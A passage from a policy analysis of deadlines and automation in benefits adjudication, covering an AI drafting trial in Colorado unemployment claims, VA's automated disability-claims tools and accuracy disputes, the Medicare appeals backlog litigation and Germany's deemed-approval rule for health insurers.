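The tool may help weaker adjudicators more than the average suggests. Two participants said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated the drafts these two wrote without AI well below their colleagues' drafts, but with AI the gap disappeared. This is encouraging, because a claimant's chances should not depend on which adjudicator gets the file. But the finding is based on only two people, whom the researchers grouped by the participants' own opinions of the tool, so it needs testing with more adjudicators.

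The trial used a version of Llama 3 8B, a small model that the researchers could adapt and run inside the state's secure system. A current model might write better questions that need less editing, so the four-second result is a poor guide to how much time today's software could save. It still shows why an agency should time the editing as well as the drafting.

### Why past work was an easy comparison

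The researchers also compared the AI's unedited drafts with the questionnaires Colorado had originally sent for the claims. Reviewers preferred the AI's version in 54% of 90 comparisons and Colorado's in 31%. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold, but a state that saw only this result might conclude that the software was better than its staff.

Adjudicators working without AI did just as well against the old questionnaires. In 105 comparisons, reviewers preferred their drafts 56% of the time and the old questionnaires 26% of the time. Much of the apparent gain from AI could therefore have come from the conditions of the trial. The trial's screen put the relevant information in one place, and the participants had no backlog to clear. They may also have been more skilled than average, and may have taken more care because they knew others would examine their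 work.

If the lack of a backlog was the main reason, the result supports the first link, that time pressure lowers the quality of human decisions. Colorado could then also improve its questionnaires by giving adjudicators more time, with or without AI. But the trial can't separate these explanations, because different people wrote the old questionnaires under different conditions.

Magesh and colleagues' own reviewers favoured the unaided adjudicators over the model, so their suggestion that the model alone performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions is too generous. A more cautious version of their argument is still reasonable. When claims surge and an agency has to hire beginners, even a fairly good draft could help the new staff avoid missing important questions.

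### Editing without a backlog

Adjudicators used 22% of the AI's drafts without changes and almost completely rewrote 1%. They edited the rest, and the reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the AI's unedited drafts. The researchers found no sign that adjudicators relied on the tool too much or too little.

Some drafts need no changes, so an unedited draft is not necessarily a sign of over-reliance. To measure over-reliance directly, the researchers would have had to identify bad drafts and count how many the adjudicators accepted. The laboratory experiments did this by planting errors. The evidence from Colorado, that adjudicators made many edits and that the edits generally helped, is reassuring but less precise.

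The bigger limitation is that these adjudicators had time to edit. Their editing improved the drafts but used up the time that the AI had saved. In an office with thousands of late claims, managers would want adjudicators to work faster, and the easiest way to do that would be to edit less. The share of unedited drafts could then rise well above 22%, and the office would report a time saving that the trial did not find.

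A trial during a real backlog would be more informative, especially if it varied the number of claims each adjudicator had to finish. Researchers could then see whether busier adjudicators saved time sensibly, by no longer polishing good drafts while still correcting the worst ones. If they also corrected fewer of the bad drafts, that would be good evidence for the third link, that time pressure makes reviewers defer to the automation.

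Magesh and colleagues also propose using the tool earlier, while the claimant is filling in the application. If the software detected missing information and prompted the claimant to supply it then, the adjudicator might not need to send a questionnaire. The researchers have not tested this, but it could shorten the wait by weeks in some cases without reducing the time an adjudicator spends on the decision.

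## Veterans' disability claims: faster decisions and disputed accuracy

The best American case for automating an office under pressure to decide quickly comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). VA officials told Congress in April 2026 that the average time to process a disability claim had fallen from 141 days to 81 since January 2025, and that accuracy was above 94%, its highest in two years, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing, but Dems worry*. VA was extending its automated tools to more claims during the same period. If the figures are right, an agency can automate more and decide faster without losing accuracy. But members of Congress dispute the accuracy figure, and software was not the only reason VA's decisions got faster.

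### The 125-day target

VA set its own target of deciding disability claims within 125 days, which no statute requires. It counts claims pending longer than that as its backlog. A veteran whose claim passes day 125 keeps waiting, since the claim is neither granted nor denied by default.

Unlike the unemployment standards, this target gives managers a reason to finish late cases, because VA's backlog falls by one whenever someone decides an overdue claim. But a 400-day-old claim with thousands of pages counts the same as a simple claim that is a week late, so managers can shrink the backlog fastest by starting with the simple claims.

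In March 2013, the chairman of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs said that 70% of 895,000 pending claims were more than 125 days old. This backlog grew again during the pandemic and after the PACT Act of 2022, which extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances. It fell below 100,000 in February 2026, for the first time since 2020. VA Secretary Doug Collins now wants to decide every claim in 30 to 40 days, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military.

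### What Automated Decision Support does

VA's main tool, Automated Decision Support (ADS), does its work before anyone decides the claim. Veterans Benefits Administration (2022), a guide from the branch of VA that handles claims, lists its functions:

| Step | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Intake | Reads typed or handwritten forms and identifies the conditions claimed |
| Eligibility | Checks whether the claim suits automation, and sends it to an employee if not |
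| Evidence | Requests records and extracts data from them |
| Examination | Orders or drafts a request for a medical examination where the claim needs one |
| Summary | Lists the key evidence for the employee who will decide |

For example, if a sailor claims a benefit that depends on where a ship went, the software can check whether the ship came within 12 nautical miles of a qualifying area. An adjudicator, whom VA calls a rater, then decides whether military service caused the condition and how severe it is. Other employees prepare and authorise the award.

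ADS does not propose a rating. VA had planned a separate program to do that, but told The War Horse it had paused the project indefinitely. Much of ADS is not AI in the usual sense. The head of VA's automation office told GovCIO Media that its language model was one part of a "rules-based process".

### The case for speed without loss of quality

Paul Shute, VA's former director of benefits automation, told The War Horse that about 86% of the time a claim was pending went on gathering evidence, making sense of it and getting a decision to the veteran. Making the decision was one of the quickest parts. If nearly all of that 86% was evidence work, that work took about 121 of the 141 days. Halving it would cut the total to about 80 days without reducing the time raters spend deciding claims.

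The accuracy figures fit this account. VA's press secretary said that accuracy had fallen to 90% by the end of the Biden administration, so it recovered while decisions were getting faster. This suggests that faster decisions need not be less accurate.

However, accuracy had been close to 97% in spring 2022, before VA hired about 10,000 employees to process PACT Act claims. They needed training, and their inexperience may explain the fall in accuracy. If so, their growing experience may explain the recovery better than the software does. Even at 94%, the share of issues VA gets wrong is twice what it was at 97%, and VA's own accuracy target is 98%.

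### Correct issues and correct claims

The 94% figure is the share of individual medical issues that VA decided correctly. Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out at the April hearing that VA's figure for whole claims was 83.31%. Both figures can be true because a veteran may claim for several conditions at once, and a mistake on any one makes the whole claim count as wrong.

If errors are independent and VA gets each issue right 94% of the time, the chance that it gets all n issues in a claim right is 0.94ⁿ. For a claim with three issues, that is about 83%.

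| Issues in the claim | Chance that every issue is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 54% |

Errors may not be independent, since a missing medical record can cause mistakes on several issues in the same claim. The share of three-issue claims decided entirely correctly could range from 82%, if no claim had more than one mistake, to 94%, if every claim with a mistake had all three issues wrong.

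Sandra Flint, a senior VA official, defended the switch to counting issues on the grounds that it gives more detail about what goes wrong inside a claim. This is a good reason, because managers can see which conditions raters misjudge. The issue-based figure also does not fall merely because veterans list more conditions. But veterans want to know whether VA got the decision right, and the whole-claim figure comes closer to measuring that. It was 83.31%, meaning that about one claim in six contained an error, though not necessarily one that changed the payment.

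Switching from whole-claim accuracy to issue-level accuracy can hide a decline. If veterans began claiming for four conditions instead of three, and accuracy on each issue stayed at 94%, whole-claim accuracy would drop from 83% to 78%, but a department that published only issue-level accuracy would report no change.

Comparing figures from before and after the switch is even riskier. At the 2013 Senate hearing, the chairman gave VA's accuracy for fiscal year 2012 as 86%. If that figure referred to whole claims, it should be compared with about 83%, which would mean accuracy has slipped. Comparing it with 94% would wrongly suggest a large improvement.

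Reported accuracy also depends on the period covered. In a March letter to VA, Representative Steve Cohen (2026) called the latest three-month whole-claim accuracy of 81.73% "startling" and said accuracy appeared to be falling. VA's April testimony instead gave 12-month accuracy by issue, which was 93.95%, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. The War Horse later found the whole-claim figure at 84%, so the decline Cohen saw did not last. VA still publishes both measures every week, which limits how much VA's choice of measure can conceal.

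### What inspectors found in the files

VA's routine checks have missed serious problems. One senior employee in Philadelphia authorised about 85,300 claims in three years, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025). The employee averaged 4.7 minutes per claim, compared with about 21 for colleagues elsewhere. Inspectors reopened 32 of the decisions and found at least one error in 27, though some errors were procedural and did not affect benefits. VA had checked less than 1% of the employee's work and found its quality acceptable.

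The review was nominal even though no AI was involved. The employee accounted for more than 35% of the office's annual goal for completed claims, and that goal counted toward the director's performance assessment, so managers had a reason not to look too closely. VA has told Congress that it now flags unusually high output for extra checks, according to The Nimitz Group's *Faster, Better, or Both*.

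The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023) found that the first version of ADS produced summaries for high blood pressure claims that missed some readings, got others wrong and left out medicines. Inspectors checked 60 decisions and found 16 inaccurate, which they blamed mainly on guidance to raters that departed from VA's manual. VA's internal review had given a score of 100% to summaries that the inspectors found deficient. VA later improved the software, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025.

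Software has granted some claims from veterans' survivors with no human involvement, sending those it cannot grant to staff, although VA officials say that a trained employee decides every disability claim. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) sampled 160 of about 8,100 such grants. The evidence supported most of them, yet nearly all the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault. Many letters left out findings in the survivor's favour, which bind VA in later disputes.

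Nine of the 160 had payment errors. That suggests an error rate of about 5%, but the estimate is imprecise, and the inspectors reported only a rate of "at least 2 percent". They did not sample manual decisions, so it is unclear whether staff would have done better. VA insisted that the automated decisions were lawful but agreed to improve the letters and tighten its quality checklist, which was less rigorous than the one for manual claims.

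The PACT Act directed VA to plan its automation on the principle that it "should not be end-to-end". VA was already using end-to-end automation to grant some survivors' claims, but did not mention this to Congress in its plan.

Employees can also make mistakes when they overrule software. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined rules-based tools that warn raters of conflicts and calculate ratings from details they enter. Staff overrode these tools about 50,800 times in six months of 2024. Inspectors estimated that about 5,200 of these overrides were unwarranted, which implies that about nine in ten were justified. This is some evidence that staff do not defer to the software wholesale, but the figures cover only overrides, so they do not measure how often staff accepted a wrong answer.

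### Wrong output and fewer examiners

Jason Anderson, who left his job as a rater in May 2025, told The War Horse that ADS helped him process more claims but was "really hit or miss". He often had to find what it had missed. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reported similar complaints from employees, who said the tool's mistakes can lead to delayed or denied benefits.

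The employees' union, AFGE, said in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) that software screens private medical records for 15 to 30 days before staff can see them, and then sometimes misstates what the veteran is claiming or marks a claim as ready when it is not. Automation may be adding to the wait on those claims. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, also warned that correcting AI's mistakes can make an adjudicator's job harder, U.S. Medicine reported. In his written testimony, *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), Thomas added that VA had not completed 15 of the 43 improvements GAO had recommended for the programme since 2021.

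VA also has fewer people to catch mistakes. Representative Nikki Budzinski said it had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. VA says the tools only support its staff and that a rater who notices a gap can look for the missing information.

Whether raters check the whole file depends on how much time they have. They have daily quotas, as Social Security judges have annual ones, and the union says managers do not consistently reduce the quota even when the computer system fails. If managers also make no allowance for time spent correcting the software, a rater who checks the whole file falls behind a colleague who trusts the summary.

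### What appeals can reveal

*The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that the number of veterans waiting for a higher-level review, in which a more senior employee re-examines the same evidence, has doubled since January 2025. One veteran's denial letter cited a medical opinion his doctor never gave and mentioned conditions he did not have. He suspected that someone had copied text from another veteran's letter.

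VA says the number of appeals has risen but the rate has stayed at about 11% of decisions. VA processed about 2.5 million claims in fiscal year 2024 and 3 million in 2025, so an unchanged rate would produce 20% more appeals. If reviewers had only just been keeping up, the extra cases would accumulate and could have doubled the queue without a rise in the error rate. However, veterans have a year to challenge a decision, so the 11% figure cannot yet fully reflect the months when VA decided claims fastest.

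Veterans can also file a supplemental claim with new evidence. They filed 685,669 in fiscal year 2025, and roughly half won something, according to CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans. Because the evidence is new, a win does not prove that the first decision was wrong. Reversals at higher-level review are a better sign of error because the evidence has not changed. Cohen asked VA how many decisions made with AI had gone to review or appeal, and how many had contained errors. Comparing those figures with the same figures for other decisions would help far more in judging accuracy than knowing the size of the queue.

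Even good appeals data would miss errors in veterans' favour, because few veterans would appeal against being paid too much. *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (Barrett, 2026) reports that VA made at least one error in each of 17,900 disability cases in the year to May 2025, including overpayments for painful scars.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

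The backlog was already falling before 2025. Takano (2026), in *Ranking Member Takano's Remarks at Hearing on VA Disability Claims Backlog*, put the peak at about 425,000 claims in summer 2024. VA reported a 66% fall between 20 January 2025 and March 2026, to just under 90,000. This implies a starting point of about 265,000, so nearly half of the fall from the peak came before 20 January 2025. Takano, a Democrat, also noted that VA had predicted in 2022 that the backlog would drop to about 100,000 by February 2025, a level it reached a year late. That forecast may have assumed more staff and automation, so it does not show what would have happened without them.

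In April 2025, VA was receiving about 10,000 claims a day and processing 11,000, according to The Fulcrum. At that rate, the queue would shrink by 250,000 claims over 250 working days, shortening waits even if each claim took as much work as before.

Overtime added to the difference. From May 2025, with a break late in the year, VA required claims processors to work up to 25 extra hours a month, about 16% on top of a 160-hour month. The increase was smaller over earlier periods when processors already worked 20 extra hours. Staff hired between 2021 and 2024 had also gained experience, and VA improved the system that moves claims to offices with spare capacity.

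ADS probably helped too, because it targets evidence gathering, the longest stage of a claim. But 80% of the 600,000 pending claims were still at that stage in July 2026, so automation had not removed the bottleneck. VA told inspectors in 2022 that it could not yet determine the tool's effect on speed, and in its 2026 testimony it credited automation and better use of resources together. These figures don't support crediting AI with most of the 60 days saved.

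VA could use its own records to better estimate how ADS affects waits and errors. Because it extended the tool in stages, from 57 types of condition in January 2023 to more than 170, it could compare claims for newly covered conditions with claims for conditions not yet covered.

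## When the deadline is missed: Medicare appeals and German health insurance

Medicare appeals and German public health insurance both have rules for what happens when a decision is late, and these rules also determine who bears the consequences of the delay. VA's 125-day target has no such rule. If a hospital's Medicare appeal isn't decided on time, the hospital can take it to the next level. If a German insurer doesn't decide a patient's request on time, the request legally counts as approved.

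### The 90-day limit for Medicare judges

A hospital that Medicare refuses to pay can appeal four times within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) before it goes to court. Contractors handle the first two levels and have 60 days for each. At the third, an administrative law judge must hold a hearing and decide within 90 days. The Medicare Appeals Council then has 90 days for the fourth. If the judge misses that deadline, the hospital may "escalate" the appeal to the council. It then loses its hearing before a judge, and the council holds hearings only when a case raises an extraordinary question, according to *American Hospital Association v. Burwell* (2016), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

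This system mostly met its deadlines until the government began auditing old payments. Recovery auditors, private contractors that HHS fully introduced in 2010, look for claims that Medicare should not have paid. Congress required HHS to pay them according to what they collect, an incentive much like the one in the WISeR pilot. Hospitals can appeal an auditor's finding like any other refusal, and appeals to the judges rose from 59,600 in fiscal year 2011 to 384,151 in 2013. According to the law review article *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, the judges issued 79,377 decisions in 2013, or about one for every five new appeals.

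The audits were one cause of the backlog, and HHS acknowledged that 46% of the pending appeals came from them. Medicare was also growing as baby boomers turned 65, and some providers had decided to appeal every denial. Many appeals were justified, since the government's lawyer conceded that 43% of those that reached a judge succeeded.

By 2014 the average judge was already resolving more than twice as many appeals a year as in 2009. The share of appeals that ended in a complete win for the hospital or other appellant fell from 53% in 2012 to 25% in 2017, according to Judge Karen Henderson's dissent in the D.C. Circuit's *American Hospital Association v. Price* (2017). Busier Social Security judges grant only slightly fewer claims, so haste is unlikely to explain a fall this large. Providers who appeal every denial send in more weak cases, which would lower the success rate however carefully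 the judges read.

Even at the faster pace, the judges could decide only about 72,000 appeals a year. In December 2013 their chief told hospitals that the office had stopped assigning appeals to judges and would not resume for at least two years. Escalating to the council was little help, because it had delays too. The D.C. Circuit thought escalation might be an adequate remedy for occasional lateness, but not when nearly every appeal was late. HHS takes back disputed money after the second level of appeal, so hospitals went without it while they waited. Baxter Regional Medical Center in Arkansas lacked the cash to replace a failing roof over its surgery department.

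### A court order to clear the backlog

The American Hospital Association and three hospital organisations sued in May 2014, asking a federal court to make HHS meet its deadlines. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case, partly because HHS was short of money and was already working on the problem. The appeals court revived it in February 2016. The court warned that an order would probably be necessary unless HHS and Congress made meaningful progress by the end of the next full budget cycle.

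In December 2016 Boasberg ordered HHS to cut the backlog by 30% by the end of 2017, 60% by the end of 2018, 90% by the end of 2019 and 100% by the end of 2020. The hospitals had proposed those dates, and HHS had offered no alternative. HHS objected that it could comply only by paying claims "regardless of the merit of those claims", which Medicare law forbids. It also argued that the schedule would backfire, because providers who knew HHS had to settle would file more weak appeals and hold out for money.

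The figures partly supported HHS's position. By 2017 the judges could decide about 90,000 appeals a year, while HHS had been receiving at least 200,000 a year even with most of the audits suspended. In August 2017 the D.C. Circuit threw out the schedule. The court opened its opinion with "Ought implies can" and held that Boasberg should have first established that HHS could lawfully do what he ordered. Henderson dissented, writing that HHS had not proved that compliance was impossible and that further delay would harm the hospitals.

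If HHS was right, the order would have worked much like deemed approval, because an agency that cannot decide a case in time, and is not allowed to leave it undecided, has to pay the claim.

HHS had already done something similar voluntarily. In 2014 it offered hospitals 68% of the value of short inpatient stays if they dropped their appeals, including appeals of claims that a judge had already rejected. It paid nearly $1.5 billion to settle 346,000 claims, or about $4,300 each, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Settlement split*. In November 2017, while the impossibility argument was back before Boasberg, HHS announced another settlement at 62% for providers with fewer than 500 appeals, each for $9,000 or less (American Hospital Association, 2017).

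A flat rate ignores the merit of each claim, so it overpays hospitals with hopeless appeals and underpays those with strong ones. The 68% is well above the 43% success rate before judges, but close to the 66% of completed appeals against auditors that hospitals said they had won in the association's own survey. That survey probably overstates the true rate, because hospitals choose which denials to appeal and whether to respond.

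In March 2018 Congress gave HHS $182.3 million to deal with the backlog. HHS then projected that it could more than double the number of appeals it decided and clear the backlog in fiscal year 2022. In November 2018, in *American Hospital Association v. Azar*, Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered HHS to meet those projections. It had to cut the backlog by 19% by the end of fiscal year 2019, 49% by the end of 2020, 75% by the end of 2021 and 100% by the end of 2022. The projections made his decision easy, because HHS could hardly argue that its own forecast was impossible to meet. He allowed HHS to return to court if Congress cut the funding.

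### What cleared the backlog

HHS reported its progress to the court every quarter. The figures below come from HHS's *Medicare Appeals Dashboard FY 2020 Q1* (2020) and HHS's *Medicare Appeals Dashboard* (2022):

| Fiscal year | New appeals | Appeals removed | Removed through settlements | Pending at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 240,360 | 121,364 | 42,483 | 886,418 |
| 2016 | 184,240 | 395,128 | 246,243 | 675,530 |
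| 2017 | 112,933 | 209,780 | 94,609 | 578,683 |
| 2018 | 62,762 | 224,247 | 80,137 | 417,198 |
| 2019 | 43,887 | 168,568 | 20,089 | 292,517 |
| 2020 | 29,729 | 156,983 | 7,891 | 165,263 |
| 2021 | 31,400 | 136,601 | 18,179 | 60,062 |

More than half of the fall in the backlog from 2015 to 2021 came before the November 2018 order. Settlements accounted for 51% of the appeals that HHS removed from 2016 to 2018 and 10% of those it removed from 2019 to 2021. The judges' office removed most of the rest.

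The drop in new appeals was just as important. If providers had kept filing at the 2015 rate, about 721,000 appeals would have arrived from 2019 to 2021. HHS removed 462,000 in those years, so the backlog would have grown despite the extra judges. Appeals against auditors fell from 47,929 in 2015 to 485 in 2019. But about three-quarters of the total drop was in other appeals, and HHS's figures do not show why those fell.

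The new money paid for many more judges. The Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, which employs them, had planned to expand from 92 judge-led teams to as many as 198, and Congress funded 170, according to the American Hospital Association (2022). The money doubled the office's capacity, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS got rid of most of Medicare appeal backlog, ending legal battle*. But the number of appeals it disposed of rose by only two-thirds, from 82,240 in 2017 to 136,699 in 2020, and the later figure includes some settlements. The office also removed some appeals without a hearing, including 27,607 from a single company, Lincare, that it dismissed in 2019.

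HHS comfortably beat the order's first three targets but missed the last. With 19,802 appeals left in September 2022, it told the court it was unlikely to reach zero on time. Some appeals bundle hundreds or thousands of claims, and HHS said it could finish every appeal within 90 days only by settling or paying whatever was still open on the last day. The court gave HHS until the end of March 2023 to reach 98%.

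By then only 663 appeals were more than 90 days old, according to the American Hospital Association and HHS's *Joint Status Report* (2023). HHS called this a reduction of 99.84%, which slightly overstates the improvement because the starting figure of 426,594 included appeals that were not yet late. HHS reports that the average time to a decision fell from 1,430 days in fiscal year 2020 to 71 in 2024. The average peaked while the backlog was shrinking quickly because closing very old appeals raises that year's average.

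The deadline probably did bring the extra capacity, but slowly and indirectly. No court-ordered schedule was in force when Congress voted the $182.3 million, because the appeals court had thrown out the first one and Boasberg had not yet issued the second. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Reports Whistleblower Disclosure of $30 Million in Waste at HHS’s Office* (2026) instead puts the court order before the extra funding. Congress did face a lawsuit that the hospitals had a good chance of winning, and they could bring it only because the statute set the 90-day limit. But HHS had also asked for the money repeatedly, so Congress might eventually have provided it without the lawsuit.

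The money arrived about seven years after the surge began, and getting it took a case brought by a national association with billions of dollars at stake. People appealing over a few hundred dollars would have found such a case harder to sustain.

Over-delegation to software does not seem to have been part of the solution. HHS's figures have categories for settlements, combined appeals and cases sent back to earlier reviewers, but none for automated decisions. This counts against the idea that a hard deadline inevitably leads to automation. But most of the work took place before language models could draft a plausible ruling, so an office in the same position today would have an option HHS lacked.

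Hiring for a surge also left about 40 of the office's 120 legal teams without enough work afterwards, which wasted some $30 million in 2023 and 2024, according to the Office of Special Counsel. By August 2025 the office had lost 185 employees, about 23% of its staff. The waste was small compared with the $6.6 billion that providers had billed for the claims in dispute in 2017, but a manager who remembers it may prefer software for the next surge.

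### Why disability claimants could not get the same order

The hospitals could enforce the 90-day limit because Congress had written it into the Medicare law. People appealing disability decisions had no such limit, and in *Heckler v. Day* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court barred lower courts from creating one for all of them.

Leon Day, from Vermont, waited 167 days for officials to reconsider their decision to stop his disability benefits, and then 173 days for a hearing. A federal trial court gave the government 90 days for each step in all such Vermont cases. If the government missed a deadline, it generally had to start paying benefits, which it could recover if the claimant eventually lost.

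The Supreme Court overturned the order by five votes to four. The government accepted that claimants had a right to a hearing within a reasonable time. But Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, found that Congress had considered fixed deadlines for disability appeals almost every year since 1975 and had always rejected them because it was concerned about the quality of decisions. A House committee had warned in 1982 that strict limits could lead to wrong decisions in difficult cases. Congress had set a 90-day limit for other disputes in a related benefit programme but exempted disability claims, so the lack of a deadline for disability appeals looked deliberate. Powell also worried that different deadlines in different states would force the government to keep moving staff around. Courts could still help individuals who had waited unreasonably long.

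Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that the Vermont order did not rush judges, because it limited the wait for a hearing but not the time a judge could take to decide afterwards. It also had nine exceptions, including when a claimant sent new medical evidence or agreed to another examination. Ninety days was the government's own stated policy. The trial court had looked at 77 reconsiderations and found unexplained periods of inactivity in each of the 27 that took longer than 90 days. In the 28 months after the hearing limit took effect, the government missed it once, and it sent no extra staff to Vermont.

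Marshall had the better evidence about Vermont. An office can move an idle file along sooner without reducing the time someone has to read it. But his figures measured only punctuality, so they can't show whether decisions stayed as accurate. The majority relied mostly on legislators' opinions about quality, although it also cited a congressional staff report that New York and New Jersey had sped up disability cases in ways that reduced quality. The two sides were partly arguing about different kinds of deadline. Limiting how long a file sits idle is much less dangerous than limiting how long someone can spend deciding it.

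### Germany's three-week rule

German law went further than the Vermont court. Since 2013, section 13(3a) of Book V of the Social Code has given public health insurers three weeks to decide a patient's request for treatment, or five if they seek a medical opinion. An insurer that needs longer must explain why in writing before the deadline. If it misses the deadline without giving a sufficient reason, the law treats the request as approved, and a patient who then buys the necessary treatment can claim back the cost.

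The statute did not make clear what this approval entitled a patient to when the insurer could lawfully have refused the request. In March 2016 the Federal Social Court, Germany's highest court for such disputes, ruled for a patient who had requested psychotherapy. The insurer had sought an opinion on the request without telling the patient, so it could not rely on the five-week limit. The court treated the resulting approval like an ordinary one. A patient could demand the treatment itself, without paying first, as long as it was not obviously outside what public insurance covers and the patient could reasonably consider it necessary. The court reasoned that the rule would otherwise be of little use to people who could not afford to pay in advance.

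In May 2020 the court reversed itself and held that a missed deadline does not entitle the patient to the treatment. The patient has only a provisional right to buy the treatment and be reimbursed, and loses that right if they knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that the insurer did not owe the treatment. The insurer can still examine the request after the deadline and refuse it.

The reversal greatly reduced the cost of being late. Suppose a €2,000 request is still unread on the last day. Under the 2016 reading, letting the deadline pass would cost the insurer €2,000. If the insurer instead denied the request without reading it, and one in ten patients successfully challenged such a denial, the average cost would be €200. Under the 2020 reading, the insurer pays for its lateness only when the patient buys the treatment in good faith. If three in ten do, letting the deadline pass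 costs an average of €600, leaving aside requests that the insurer later approves on the merits. Denying the request unread then saves an average of €400 compared with missing the deadline, down from €1,800 under the 2016 reading.

An insurer could also get more time without denying the request, either by asking for a medical opinion, which added two weeks, or by sending a letter explaining the delay. Both are proper when a case needs more work, but an overloaded insurer has a reason to use them even when the case does not.

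The two rulings are not evidence that insurers acted on these incentives, but the change of law offers a good way to test whether they did. If deemed approval caused hurried denials, refusals should have bunched at the end of the third and fifth weeks, as drug approvals bunched before the FDA's deadline, and this bunching should have eased after May 2020. Researchers could look for the same pattern in denials drafted by software, although better software might increase such denials whatever the courts decided.

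### Who pays for the delay

Each default puts the cost of lateness on somebody different, and each makes a different shortcut attractive:

| What the law provides at expiry | Example | Who bears the cost of delay | Shortcut it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Germany under the 2016 ruling | Insurer | Denying before the deadline |
| Refund if the patient buys the treatment | Germany since 2020 | Insurer, or patients who cannot pay first | Leaving requests from poorer patients undecided |
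| Interim payment | Vermont before the Supreme Court ruling | Agency, unless it recovers the money | Holding a quick hearing |
| Denial with a right to appeal | Private Medicare plans | Patient | Letting the deadline pass |
| Escalation | Medicare judges | Hospital | Leaving late cases for the next level |

Full approval puts the most pressure on the office to decide, but also to issue quick denials, with or without software. The public may bear part of the cost, since contributions pay for treatments that the insurer would have refused after a proper review. HHS's warning about weak Medicare appeals also applies here. If applicants know that an overloaded office pays by default, some will send requests they would not otherwise have made.

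When a missed deadline counts as a denial, the office no longer faces that pressure, and the patient has to start an appeal, which many people will not do. An office can therefore be late for years with few consequences unless a regulator intervenes.

How much escalation helps depends on the office that receives the appeal. A hospital with one late appeal and a strong written case can benefit, because it skips the queue and loses little by giving up the hearing. When hundreds of thousands of appeals are late, sending them to a smaller body that is also behind would mostly move the backlog there. The hospital also has to choose between waiting for the judge it is entitled to and accepting a lesser review, even though the government caused the delay.

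Interim payment comes closest to dealing with the delay separately from the merits of the claim. In Vermont the claimant would have had money to live on, and the government could still have considered the case carefully and refused it. But a claimant who lost might have to repay months of benefits already spent on food and rent. If the government could not recover the money, it would bear the loss and have more reason to decide quickly. Interim payment also works better for a monthly benefit than for an operation, because an operation cannot be undone.

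## How to write a response-time rule that leaves time for human review

The expiry default determines who bears the consequences of a late decision, but whether the office can decide on time without cutting its reviews short depends on the rest of the rule. Legislators can protect review time in several ways, though each has drawbacks and gives an overloaded office a new way to cheat.

### The Administrative Conference's advice

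In December 2023, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted general recommendations on timeliness. It repeated its 1978 advice that Congress leave most time limits to the agencies. It said Congress should set a limit itself only in rare circumstances.

When Congress does set a specific deadline, ACUS asks it to allow for surges and unusually complex cases. The statute should also state what happens when the agency is late and whether people can sue over the delay, and Congress should consider whether the agency needs more resources. The 90-day limit for Medicare judges came with a right to escalate, but the extra money to meet the limit arrived only after hospitals had sued.

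ACUS also wants agencies to record how many days each case takes to reach each stage, publish average processing times, and explain how they set any targets for individual staff. Those targets should cover only work the employee controls and should allow for the mix of cases. Social Security's quota of 500 decisions a year does not adjust for that mix.

This advice is sensible but not binding, and ACUS does not suggest how long a review should take or how to stop an agency from abusing an exception. A time limit can also leave a gap between winning a claim and getting the money. A claimant who wins on day 30 and receives the first payment on day 90 has still gone 90 days without income. ACUS (2026) addressed this gap in separate recommendations, published in June, on calculating and paying benefits after an award.

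### Limits that vary with the case

A rule can give complex cases more time than simple ones, as Medicaid does for applications based on disability. An office then has less reason to rush a complex case, or hand it to software, to meet a deadline designed for simple ones. ACUS already recommends screening cases on arrival to find the straightforward ones, so staff could set each case's deadline during that screening.

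Sorting cases by complexity takes time, and people with complicated problems, who are often the sickest, wait longer. The strongest objection to sorting is that an overloaded office will label more cases complex. The rule should therefore define complexity by features an auditor can check, such as the number of conditions or pages, and require the office to publish the share of cases in each group.

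A percentage standard, like those for drug reviews and unemployment claims, gives an office leeway without requiring it to sort cases, but it leaves some claimants with no protection. An office that receives 600 cases a day and must decide 90% of them on time could decide 60 of each day's cases late, or 15,000 a year, and still meet its target. A claimant also can't easily enforce a percentage in court. Adding a second, longer limit that covers every case would largely solve both problems.

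A deadline that covers every case can still be missed. Federal rules give states 30 days to deliver food assistance, but *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that twenty states met this deadline less than 80% of the time in 2023. Alaska met it 39% of the time. State officials said they had 142 adjudicators and needed nearly 200 to clear the backlog.

### Pausing the clock

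If the deadline isn't paused while the office waits for a hospital record, the safest way to meet it may be to deny the claim for lack of evidence. The pauses in the federal rule for employer health plans help prevent this, but they make the wait longer and less predictable, and sick people have to chase paperwork.

If requesting a document pauses the deadline, an office could gain time by asking on the last day for one it doesn't need. To prevent this, a rule can allow only one pause, cap its length, and require the office to name the document and explain why it matters. It can also forbid requests for records that the office already has or could get electronically.

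The rule should also require the office to publish waiting times both with and without the pauses. If the average is nine days without pauses and 25 with them, either claimants are slow to reply or the office is using pauses to hide delay. Recording the date of each stage, as ACUS advises, would help a regulator find out which.

### Software that can approve but not refuse

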